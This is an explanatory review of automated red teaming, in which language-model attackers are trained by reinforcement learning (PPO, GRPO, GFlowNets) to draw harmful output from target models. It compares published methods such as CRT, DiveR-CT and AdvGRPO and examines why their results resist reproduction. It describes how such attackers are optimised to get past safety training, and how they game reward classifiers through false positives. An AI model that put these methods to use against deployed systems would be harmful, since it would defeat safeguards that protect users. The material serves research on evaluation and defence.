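# The missing common benchmark for red teaming by reinforcement fine-tuning, and the reproducibility problems that follow

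## What is red teaming by reinforcement fine-tuning?

Red teaming a language model means deliberately searching for inputs that make it produce harmful or otherwise unwanted output, so that its developers can fix the weakness before users encounter it. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) describes the purpose as finding weaknesses and security vulnerabilities by thinking like an adversary. At first, people did most of this work by hand. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, and hoped that openness about their methods would help the field agree on shared norms and technical standards. But hand-written attacks are expensive, and testers mostly find the failures they think to look for.

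Automated red teaming uses one language model to test another. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic arrangement, in which an attacker model writes test prompts, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. Perez and colleagues asked a pretrained model for lists of questions, without training it for the task, and put half a million of the questions to a chatbot. The classifier marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive. After they trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, the highest rate rose above 40%.

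In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and the training program makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) applies this to a model that has already learned to write from ordinary text. Some companies sell a service under the same name that lets customers adapt a hosted model to their own tasks. In the red-teaming literature, RFT means training the attacker. The target usually stays unchanged, but some researchers also train it as a defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an example.

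Many groups have now built attackers this way, and it is hard to say whose works best. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a common benchmark, attributes much of the difficulty to small differences in implementation. Those differences only make sense once the training procedure is clear.

### One training step

The program draws a starting text for the attacker from a dataset, such as the opening words of a film review or an instruction to write a question on some subject. The attacker continues from this text, and its output is the adversarial prompt. The program passes the prompt to the target, together with the starting text in some set-ups, and the target writes a response. A reward model scores the response, often by estimating the probability that it is toxic. The program then uses the score to adjust the attacker's weights and draws the next batch of starting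 texts.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the aim of all this as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid z)\big)\right]$$

Here *z* is the starting text, π is the attacker (called the policy in reinforcement learning), *y* is the target's response to the attacker's prompt, and *R* is the reward model. The β term penalizes the attacker for drifting away from the original model π_ref. Without that term, the objective is only to maximize the average reward.

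The method needs very little access to the target. Perez and colleagues did not assume that they could see inside the target or compute gradients through it or the classifier; they needed only a score for each prompt. But a single score gives the training algorithm little feedback, because the attacker chose every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. The algorithm has to use that one score to make each token more or less likely next time.

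### From a score to an update: PPO and GRPO

Most of the attackers that Zheng and colleagues review learned by proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Two quantities drive it. The advantage *A* measures how much better an action turned out than expected. The ratio *r* is the probability that the updated model gives to a token, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the prompt. PPO maximises

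$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

With ε = 0.2, the value Schulman and colleagues suggest, raising the probability of a token with an advantage of +1 increases the expression only until the ratio reaches 1.2. Lowering the probability of a token with an advantage of −1 increases it only until the ratio falls to 0.8. Clipping therefore removes the attacker's incentive to take a larger step on the same batch, but does not strictly prevent one. If an update has gone the wrong way and a token with an advantage of −1 now has a ratio of 1.5, the minimum is −1.5 rather than the clipped −1.2, so the full penalty still applies and pushes the model back.

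In the original PPO experiments, which used simulated robots rather than language, scores depended on clipping and on the clipping constant ε. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. The differences may not be the same size when PPO trains a model to write prompts, but a paper that reports only "we used PPO" omits a constant that changed the score by 0.12 in these experiments.

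Computing an advantage requires an expected reward to compare the actual reward with. PPO gets this expectation from a value function, a second network that learns during training to predict the reward still to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives two reasons to avoid this network. It is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of memory use and computation, and it has to make a prediction at every token even though the reward typically arrives only at the last one.

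GRPO drops the value function and compares outputs with each other. The attacker writes a group of *G* prompts from the same starting text, each prompt earns its own reward, and the advantage of prompt *i* is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *r* now stands for a reward and no longer for PPO's ratio. Every token in the prompt receives this same advantage, and the clipped expression from PPO does the rest.

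Suppose the attacker writes four prompts, and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The program makes the tokens of the first and fourth prompts more likely and those of the middle two less likely. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the program reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. These figures use a divisor of four to compute the standard deviation. Statistical software also commonly uses a divisor of three, which in the first example gives a standard deviation of 0.58 and advantages of about ±0.87.

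If all four prompts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The group holds no information about which prompt was better, so Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantages to zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Tied rewards are a practical difficulty in red teaming because an untrained attacker facing a well-defended target may fail in nearly every group. Rewards that give partial credit help by making ties less likely.

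Dividing by the standard deviation erases the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. Noise in the second decimal place of a reward model's scores can therefore affect training as strongly as a real difference. Implementations often add a small constant to the divisor, but this weakens the effect only when the spread of rewards is tiny.

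### Holding the attacker near its starting point

Clipping limits how far one update moves the attacker from its previous version. Over hundreds of updates it could still wander anywhere, including into strings that happen to score well and mean nothing. The KL penalty limits the total distance from the original model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities over the outputs of the first:

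$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

The penalty is zero when the attacker and the original model are equally likely to write a prompt. If the attacker has become 100 times as likely as the original model to write it, the logarithm of that ratio is about 4.6. With a weight β of 0.1, the penalty lowers the prompt's reward by 0.46, a large reduction when the maximum reward is 1.

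Papers put the penalty in different places. According to *DeepSeekMath*, PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at each token. GRPO instead adds it to the training loss, which keeps it out of the advantage. Perez and colleagues weighted the penalty by α and the reinforcement learning loss by 1 − α, then added them. *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration. A coefficient of 0.3 in one paper therefore cannot be compared with 0.04 in another without both formulas.

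Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, also restricts the attacker, though its purpose is to make training more efficient. *LoRA* (2021) proposed freezing the pretrained weights and training only a pair of thin matrices beside each adapted weight matrix. For a square matrix of 4,096 rows, this means training 65,536 numbers at rank 8 instead of about 16.8 million. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. Switching off the added matrices restores the original model, which Bullwinkel and colleagues use in RFT to compute the KL penalty without a second copy in memory. *LoRA* reports quality on a par with full fine-tuning or better, but on ordinary language tasks, so its results don't show whether an attacker trained this way finds the same prompts as a fully fine-tuned one.

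### Why training for success alone narrows the attacker

A red team wants to find many different failures. An attacker that finds one and keeps repeating it scores very well on the training objective but is of little use to the developer. Perez and colleagues saw this at the weakest KL penalty they tried, where more than 40% of the replies were offensive but 78% of the attacker's questions contained the same word.

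The training objective explains why an attacker can narrow to a few prompt patterns, a problem called diversity collapse. If two prompts always succeed, an attacker that writes each of them half the time has an average reward of 1, the same as an attacker that writes only the first, so the reward does not favour the mixture. If the first prompt happens to appear more often in a batch that also contains some failures, training raises its probability more than the second's. It then tends to appear more often in the next batch and is reinforced again. Hong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the tendency of reward maximisation to settle on a fixed output and to the lack of any incentive to try something new.

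A stronger KL penalty counteracts the narrowing by keeping the attacker closer to the original model, which writes varied text but was not much good at attacking. Hong and colleagues tried several weights and found that higher ones increased diversity but reduced success, with none achieving both. Another remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for randomness in its choice of tokens, but an attacker can vary its wording endlessly without changing the idea. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran into this problem in 2026, when their GRPO attacker collapsed onto a narrow set of framings. One recent technique kept token entropy stable but left the dominant strategy unchanged, while an adaptive entropy bonus improved diversity slightly and was hard to tune.

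Intrinsic rewards pay for novelty directly. The program keeps a record of the prompts written so far and adds a bonus to the reward for each new prompt that differs from them:

$$R_{\text{total}}=R(y)+\sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

Hong and colleagues use two such bonuses. One falls as the prompt *x* shares more runs of words with earlier prompts. The other compares sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so it can detect a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. Both bonuses shrink as the attacker repeats itself, which pushes it to try something else. Zheng and colleagues distinguish these prompt-level bonuses from state-level ones, which reward unfamiliar text at every token instead of once at the end. With either kind, researchers must choose new weights λ. If the weights are too high, the attacker favors novelty over finding harmful responses, and Hong and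 colleagues concede that the right values may depend on the model and the task.

### The score in training and the score in evaluation

The reward model supplies the score that training is meant to increase. After training, the judge determines which attacks succeeded. One classifier can fill both roles, as it did for Perez and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to assign training rewards and a separate classifier from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, to count successes. The terms vary between papers, and Zheng and colleagues use "judge" for the model that supplies the training reward.

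Keeping the reward classifier separate from the judge matters because reinforcement learning finds whatever raises the score, including the classifier's mistakes. Hong and colleagues print examples from an attack on LLaMA2, a chat model tuned to avoid toxic language. In one, the target mistakes the user for a language model and politely explains that the user therefore cannot have a medical career. The reply is silly but hardly toxic, yet the toxicity classifier gave it a 94% probability of being toxic. If the same classifier acts as judge, such a case counts as a successful attack, and more training will produce more of them. Perez and colleagues had warned of such false positives, but considered the opposite error worse because failures go unfound when the classifier overlooks a kind of harm. A separate judge is only a partial safeguard, since two classifiers with similar training data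 may well make the same mistakes.

### Three ways to check a result

Suppose a paper reports that method A beats method B. Another group can check the result by rerunning the original code on the same data, writing its own program from the paper's description, or testing whether A still beats B against a different target or with a different judge.

The terms for these checks are used inconsistently. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reserves "repeatability" for authors rerunning their own code, "reproducibility" for another team running that code on the original data, "replicability" for another team using different code, different data or both, and "adaptability" for using the original code on new data. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) collects earlier definitions, at least one of which reverses reproducibility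 and replicability. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) recounts that the Association for Computing Machinery, whose definitions many computer scientists follow, once swapped the two terms. It is safer to state whether a check involved rerunning, reimplementing, or testing under changed conditions.

A rerun with the same seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, tests whether the code and settings produce the published figure. Small discrepancies can still appear because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A rerun with new seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. Reimplementation is harder, but it can expose a gain that came from an undocumented detail of the program and had little to do with the paper's idea. Raff and colleagues cite a well-known case in reinforcement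 learning, in which Henderson and colleagues replicated recent results and found that the seed and the scale of the rewards significantly changed the apparent size of improvements.

A test under changed conditions shows how far the finding extends. If an attacker succeeds less often against a newer target, the original figure may still be correct for the original target, so this is not a failure to reproduce. A reversal of the ranking would count against the paper's claim, but only if the paper had claimed, or let readers assume, that the ranking holds in general.

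### What a comparison has to fix or report

When an experiment changes several things at once, nobody can tell which of them produced the gain. Raff and colleagues recall that papers in metric learning, the branch of machine learning that trains models to measure similarity, changed network layers and optimisers along with the method they were proposing, and so reported misleadingly large improvements over older baselines. An RFT experiment offers at least as many opportunities for this error. A comparison between two intrinsic rewards should hold everything else in the table below constant. If it cannot because the figures come from separate papers, each paper has to state its choices fully enough for a reader to see what differed.

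| Choice | What to hold fixed or state |
|---|---|
| Attacker | The original model and its size, full training or LoRA, and the sampling settings |
| Target | The exact model and version, its standing instructions, and whether it is trained too |
| Starting data | The source of starting texts or attack goals, and the split between training and evaluation |
| Reward | The reward model, its scale, and every added bonus with its weight |
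| Optimiser | The algorithm, clipping range, batch or group size, and the place and weight of the KL penalty |
| Budget | Training steps, and calls to the target in training and in evaluation, counted separately |
| Judge | The classifier, model or people deciding success, and any overlap with the reward model |
| Success rule | The threshold, the number of tries per goal, and whether the rate counts goals or attempts |
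| Diversity measure | The formula, and whether it covers all prompts or only the successful ones |
| Seeds | The number of separate training runs, and the spread of results across them |

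## How do the published experiments differ?

Perez and colleagues trained their attacker on a harm score and a KL penalty. Most later papers change that objective, train a new attacker and report that it beats one trained on the original objective. Very little else stays the same between papers. Attackers range from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters, to a Qwen model with 14 billion, and some of the targets had no safety training. The targets scored in 2024 are now badly out of date, but the scores still show how one method performed when different groups tested it.

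### What each method changes

Casper and colleagues (2023) added a reward for variety in the target's responses. Hong and colleagues call this TDiv and compared it with their own method, curiosity-driven red teaming (CRT). When they attacked Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, the TDiv attacker repeatedly generated almost the same question and got different answers. CRT instead rewards novelty in the prompts, through the two intrinsic rewards described earlier, each with a weight of 1.0. It also has an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 and, for instruction-following targets, a penalty for gibberish.

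Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, object to maximising the harm score at all. A red team has little reason to prefer a response that a classifier scores at 0.96 to one that it scores at 0.83, and an attacker that chases the difference has less freedom to vary its prompts. Their method sets a minimum for the average harm score and maximises novelty subject to that minimum. Leaving out a similar condition on gibberish, the training problem is

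$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[N+\lambda\,(H-h)\right]$$

where *H* is the harm score, *h* is the minimum, and *N* collects the novelty rewards, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. While the average harm score is below *h*, the program raises λ and harm counts for more. Once the average passes *h*, λ falls and novelty takes over. In CRT the weight on harm never changes.

DiveR-CT also changes how the program measures novelty of meaning. CRT averages a new prompt's similarity to every prompt in the history. After 100,000 prompts, one more barely changes that average, so an attacker that has found an unusual prompt can repeat it and keep most of the bonus. DiveR-CT compares the new prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. After 16 repetitions, all the neighbours are copies and the bonus is at its lowest.

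Reward maximisation itself goes in Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. They train the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, so it should still write the second-best prompt fairly often. The reward for a prompt *x* is

$$R(x)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(x,y)\big]\right)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

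Here *p*_harm is the classifier's probability that the response *y* is harmful, and *p*_ref is the probability that the reference model assigns to the prompt. Including *p*_ref keeps the prompts natural. β is a temperature, not the weight of a KL penalty. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.1, which in effect raises the classifier's score to the tenth power. If two prompts have the same *p*_ref and scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the attacker should write the first about 3.2 times as often as the second.

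The training loss for each prompt is the square of log *Z* + log π(*x*) − log *R*(*x*), where *Z* is a learned number. If the loss reaches zero for every prompt, the attacker's probability of producing each prompt equals the prompt's reward divided by *Z*. The two temperatures are hard to balance when a target seldom gives a harmful reply, so Lee and colleagues save the high-scoring prompts from this first stage, return the attacker to its initial weights and train it to imitate the saved prompts, weighting them equally. Against Gemma-2B-it, a small safety-tuned model, the GFlowNet alone succeeded with 11.57% of its prompts, and the imitation stage raised this to 85.16%.

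None of these attackers has an assigned goal, and any toxic response counts. As Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker a goal to pursue and added a diversity reward based on sentence embeddings. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assign goals in their own method, AdvGRPO. GPT-4.1 rates each response from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the goal (*a*), how harmful it is (*c*) and how detailed it is (*d*), and the reward is

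$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

A refusal scores almost 0, and a response with full marks scores 1. A relevant, detailed and entirely harmless answer can score 0.5. This leniency makes tied groups rarer. A second reward scores the attacker's prompt for faithfulness to the goal, use of the assigned strategy and coherence. The program normalises each reward within its group before adding the two, because a reward that varies little would otherwise have almost no influence on the total.

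AdvGRPO can also attack over several turns, with the attacker reading each reply before it writes the next message. SEMA (Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker to write all its turns in advance, without seeing any replies. Other methods train the target as well. Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both roles, and AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues, 2025) trains two models on preferences between outputs. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable for this purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues report stable training with their own version.

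### The set-ups side by side

The table compares the experiments behind CRT, DiveR-CT, the GFlowNet attacker and AdvGRPO.

| Choice | Hong and colleagues: CRT | Zhao and colleagues: DiveR-CT | Lee and colleagues: GFlowNet | Bullwinkel and colleagues: AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | GPT-2, with two layers trained or LoRA | GPT-2 already tuned to follow instructions | GPT-2, first trained on 3,003 toxic prompts | Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B) and Qwen3.5 (9B), with LoRA |
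| Target | GPT-2 variants, Dolly-v2-7B, Llama-2-7B-chat | Frozen copy of the initial attacker, Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPT-2, Dolly-v2-7B, Gemma-2B-it, Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4.1, or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when trained as defender |
| Algorithm | PPO, in the trlx library | PPO with self-adjusting weights, in the trl library | GFlowNet training, then imitation | GRPO with separately normalised rewards |
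| Starting data | First four words of film reviews, or sets of three instructions | Sets of three instructions | Toxic prompts for the initial training only | Harmful goals from AdvBench |
| Training reward | Toxicity classifier, novelty, entropy, gibberish penalty | Novelty and entropy, with minimum standards for harm and fluency | Hate-speech classifier or Llama Guard, plus naturalness | GPT-4.1's ratings of response and prompt |
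| Judge | The reward classifier, at many thresholds | The reward classifier at 0.5, with a second classifier as a check | The reward classifier at 0.5 | HarmBench classifier |
| Diversity measure | Word overlap and embedding distance, successful prompts only | The same two and Vendi scores, successful prompts only | Embedding distance, all sampled prompts | Word overlap and embedding distance, eight attacks per goal |
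| Training budget | 100,000 prompts for film reviews, 40,000 for instructions | 512,000 prompts, or 384,000 against the Llama targets | 5,000 updates with 128 prompts each | 200 updates, with groups of eight prompts (four in multi-turn training) |
| Seeds | Three | Three | Five runs for the transfer tests | One for co-training, three for its ablation, not stated for attacker-only runs |
| Code | Public link | Public link | Public link | No link in the main text |

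The success rate in the last column measures something different. CRT succeeds if the target writes anything toxic, while AdvGRPO has to obtain a harmful answer to a particular request. A CRT attacker could reach 90% by repeating a single insult that always works. AdvGRPO can also reuse one strategy, as its collapse onto a few framings shows, but it has to adapt that strategy to each goal.

The number of calls to the target also varies widely. In the GFlowNet procedure, about half of each batch consists of new prompts, and the rest come from a store of earlier ones. Each new prompt gets five replies from the target, so 5,000 updates require about 1.6 million replies. CRT's instruction-following runs generated 40,000 prompts. If AdvGRPO's stated batch size of four counts goals, its 200 single-turn updates need only 6,400 replies. The success rates do not reflect this 250-fold range, which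 would matter to a developer who pays for each call.

A paper's description of its set-up can also be incomplete or inconsistent. In their main text, Hong and colleagues name GPT-2 as the target in their film-review test, but in the appendix they specify a GPT-2 model tuned on film reviews, which they chose because it wrote more coherent text. For the attack on Llama-2-7B-chat, they write that they changed only the target, but the appendix also lists a different toxicity classifier and standing instructions that tell the target to avoid toxic content. The new classifier made sense because Llama 2's developers had used it in their own toxicity tests, but anyone who followed only the main text would have run a different experiment.

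### What happened to CRT in later papers

CRT is the best method to trace from paper to paper because other groups adopted it as the baseline to beat. Zhao and colleagues trained it again in a different library, so their test is closer to a reimplementation than a rerun of the original program. Lee and colleagues wrote their own implementation and called it "PPO + Novelty". Neither group simply quoted the original scores, most of which appear only as curves in figures. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not use CRT as a baseline.

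| Experiment | Target | CRT's success | CRT's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, original | GPT-2 tuned on Alpaca instructions | Shown as a curve | Highest success and greatest diversity overall |
| Hong and colleagues, original | Llama-2-7B-chat | 196 prompts | No other trained attacker reported |
| Zhao and colleagues, trained again | GPT-2 tuned on Alpaca instructions | 86.8% at the default harm weight | Level with plain RL and DiveR-CT on success, between them on diversity |
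| Zhao and colleagues, trained again | Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Shown in a chart | Lowest success of the three trained attackers |
| Lee and colleagues, reimplemented | Gemma-2B-it | 0.00% | Last of six methods |
| Lee and colleagues, reimplemented | Llama-2-7B-chat | No successful prompts | Below plain RL and the GFlowNet attacker |

Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both attacked the same version of GPT-2, tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset, but they got different results for plain RL. In Hong and colleagues' original experiment, plain RL produced only a limited number of prompts that passed the higher toxicity thresholds, and CRT clearly beat it. In Zhao and colleagues' later experiment, plain RL succeeded with 88.5% of its prompts, slightly more than CRT's 86.8%.

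The length of training may explain part of this. Hong and colleagues trained every method for as long as the fastest one took to keep its average reward above 0.9 for ten epochs, so a slower learner may have had no time to catch up. Both papers also count every prompt from the training run, including the early failures. Suppose an attacker fails with its first 20,000 prompts and succeeds with 90% of the rest. It would score 45% after 40,000 prompts and 86% after 512,000, even though it learned at the same speed.

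The experiments differed in more than budget. Zhao and colleagues started with a GPT-2 attacker already tuned to follow instructions and say CRT did the same, whereas Hong and colleagues say they used ordinary GPT-2 throughout. Zhao and colleagues also used a different training library and switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Neither paper varies these things one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement remains unknown.

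CRT's advantage in diversity held up much better. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.570 for CRT and 0.037 for plain RL on a scale where higher scores mean less repeated wording. This supports the original paper's main claim, which was more about coverage than success. DiveR-CT scored 0.746 on the same scale, at almost the same success rate as CRT. The two were much closer on average distance in meaning, at 0.378 (standard error 0.012) for DiveR-CT and 0.360 (standard error 0.024) for CRT.

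The choice of diversity measure can reverse that order. Zhao and colleagues also measured the share of three-word sequences in the output that were distinct, and write that DiveR-CT consistently beat the baselines on measures of this kind. Among the runs with success near 69%, however, CRT scored 0.673 and DiveR-CT 0.648 in their table. DiveR-CT still does better in most of the paper's comparisons.

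CRT also has no single success rate that can be carried from one paper to another. Zhao and colleagues lowered the weight on harm from 1.0 to 0.4 to compare diversity at equal success, and CRT's rate fell from 86.8% to 69.2%. At a weight of 0.3 it was 44.4%. In another test, they kept the weight at 0.4 and changed only the novelty bonus, giving CRT the nearest-neighbour bonus from DiveR-CT. Success fell by 21 points, from 69.2% to 48.1%, and every diversity measure in the table rose. Because only the bonus changed, this is the clearest causal result for CRT.

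Lee and colleagues report a much more extreme result. Their version of CRT found effective prompts against GPT-2 and Dolly, though with less diversity than the GFlowNet attacker, but it found none against Gemma-2B-it. Plain RL, which they trained with an older algorithm called REINFORCE, succeeded 98.45% of the time by writing almost the same prompt over and over. Lack of training time is unlikely to explain CRT's failure, since the CRT run against Llama-2-7B-chat took more than four days, while both stages of the GFlowNet method took less than two.

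Lee and colleagues gave every trained attacker the same initial training on toxic prompts, after which the attacker succeeded against Gemma 3.94% of the time. Further training with CRT reduced that rate to zero, as one would expect if novelty dominated the reward. When the target almost never gives a harmful response, the harm score is close to zero for every prompt, so the algorithm learns mostly from differences in the novelty bonus. Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this effect against the Llama models, where CRT kept its diversity but lost much of its success.

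The size of the novelty bonus is also easy to get wrong. Hong and colleagues' printed formula adds up the similarity to every earlier prompt, so its value can grow as prompts accumulate. But their appendix describes the bonus as lying between 0 and 1, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as an average. A programmer who implemented the printed sum with a weight of 1.0 could give novelty thousands of times the intended influence. Readers cannot tell from the paper whether anything like this affected the result on Gemma, because the implementation appendix gives settings for the GFlowNet but no novelty weights for CRT.

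Different classifiers may also explain why Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that worked against Llama-2-7B-chat and Lee and colleagues found none. Hong and colleagues' classifier scored some harmless replies as toxic. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried a hate-speech classifier as the reward against Llama 2 and Gemma. Their attackers, including CRT, learned to trigger false positives, so Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, for all the safety-tuned targets. Both counts could therefore be accurate reports of what each classifier detected.

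A stricter classifier alone does not make CRT fail. Zhao and colleagues used a later version of Llama Guard as the reward against their GPT-2 target, and CRT still found plenty of successful attacks. The experiments suggest that CRT fails when the classifier is strict and the target is well defended, since useful rewards then become too rare. They do not establish this, because the attacker's initial training and the code also changed. Running the original program against Gemma with each classifier in turn would separate the effect of the classifier from that of the implementation.

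CRT ranks first in its own paper but last against Gemma. It is more diverse than plain RL in both Hong and colleagues' experiments and Zhao and colleagues' reimplementation, but its advantage in success does not appear in both, and the published runs do not show why.

### What AdvGRPO reran and what it quoted

AdvGRPO presents a different problem because some of the competing scores come from new tests and others from an earlier publication. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a defender and write that this matches the experiments in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame "to enable direct comparison". The defender's base model and the benchmarks are the same, but they did not train or test either rival. They took the baseline figures from the AdvGame paper, so even the Self-RedTeam scores come from a competitor's publication.

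The four middle columns of the table below give the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the defender, so lower is better. XSTest consists of harmless requests that sound harmful, and its column gives the percentage that the defender answered.

| Defender | Attacker used in training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 |
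| Self-RedTeam | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO | Qwen2.5-14B | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that AdvGRPO matches AdvGame on HarmBench and WildGuardTest. However, the AdvGRPO defender that equals AdvGame's HarmBench score of 4.7% trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker, twice the size of AdvGame's. With attackers of equal size, AdvGame has the lower attack rate on all four benchmarks, with a gap of 23 points on WildJailbreak. AdvGRPO's defender answers far more of the harmless XSTest requests, so some of AdvGame's safety may come from unnecessary refusals.

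Even the rows with equal attackers do not isolate the effect of the training method, because Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report matching the training data, the reward judge, the number of updates or the rule for choosing a final checkpoint. They computed their own defender scores with an evaluation suite from Ai2, a research institute, and do not report running the rival defenders through it. They could easily have checked whether the quoted and new figures were on the same scale by running the unmodified Qwen model through the suite and comparing its score with the published 18.8% on HarmBench. Each AdvGRPO score in the table also comes from a single training run.

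Bullwinkel and colleagues gave SEMA a better test. They obtained its trained attackers from the SEMA team, ran them on the same goals as AdvGRPO, and scored the responses with the same HarmBench classifier. They did not repeat SEMA's training, so the results compare two finished attackers and do not show which training method is better. Against GPT-4.1, the 14-billion-parameter SEMA attacker succeeded on 92.5% of AdvBench goals and 84.5% of HarmBench goals. AdvGRPO's multi-turn attacker of the same size succeeded on 90.0% and 91.0%, respectively.

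GPT-4.1 was also AdvGRPO's training target, which could have given AdvGRPO an advantage, so Bullwinkel and colleagues tested both attackers on three models that AdvGRPO had not trained against. AdvGRPO led on HarmBench goals against all three, by 9 to 10.5 points, while SEMA led on AdvBench goals against two of them. Because both methods had used AdvBench goals in training, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that AdvGRPO may generalise better to unfamiliar requests. The results fit that explanation, but HarmBench was the only unfamiliar set of goals tested.

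The best-controlled comparison in the paper is between trained and untrained Qwen models, rather than with a rival method. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave both the same attack instructions and tested them against GPT-4.1. With several turns allowed, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model succeeded on 59.1% of AdvBench goals, and training raised this by 30.9 points to 90.0%. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate by 62.5 points, from 27.5% to the same 90.0%. A table of final scores alone would not have shown how much of the larger model's success preceded reinforcement learning.

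## How much can the training code change the result?

CRT's rank changed when other groups retrained it, and the training library was one of several things that differed. PPO and GRPO can each be written in a few lines of mathematics, but a working program requires many more decisions, some of which affect what the attacker learns. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) calls such decisions "code-level optimizations", meaning changes to an algorithm that appear only in its code or among a paper's minor details.

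### What the formulas leave open

Suppose the attacker writes one prompt of 100 tokens and another of 400, and both have the same advantage. GRPO gives every token a loss, and the program has to combine these losses into one number. It can average within each prompt or divide every prompt's total by the same constant *C*:

$$\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{1}{C}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

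Here ℓ is the loss of one token and |*y*| is the length of the prompt. Averaging gives each token in the short prompt a weight of 1/100 and each token in the long prompt a weight of 1/400. Dividing by a constant of 300 instead gives every token in both prompts a weight of 1/300.

If both prompts failed, averaging penalises each token of the long one only a quarter as strongly as each token of the short one. An attacker that fails most of the time could therefore drift towards longer prompts even if length doesn't help it succeed. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, divides by a constant of 300, the attacker's maximum length, to avoid this bias. But dividing by a constant gives the 400-token prompt four times the total weight of the short one. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch. This also weights all tokens in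 a batch equally, but the same prompt counts for less when the other prompts are long.

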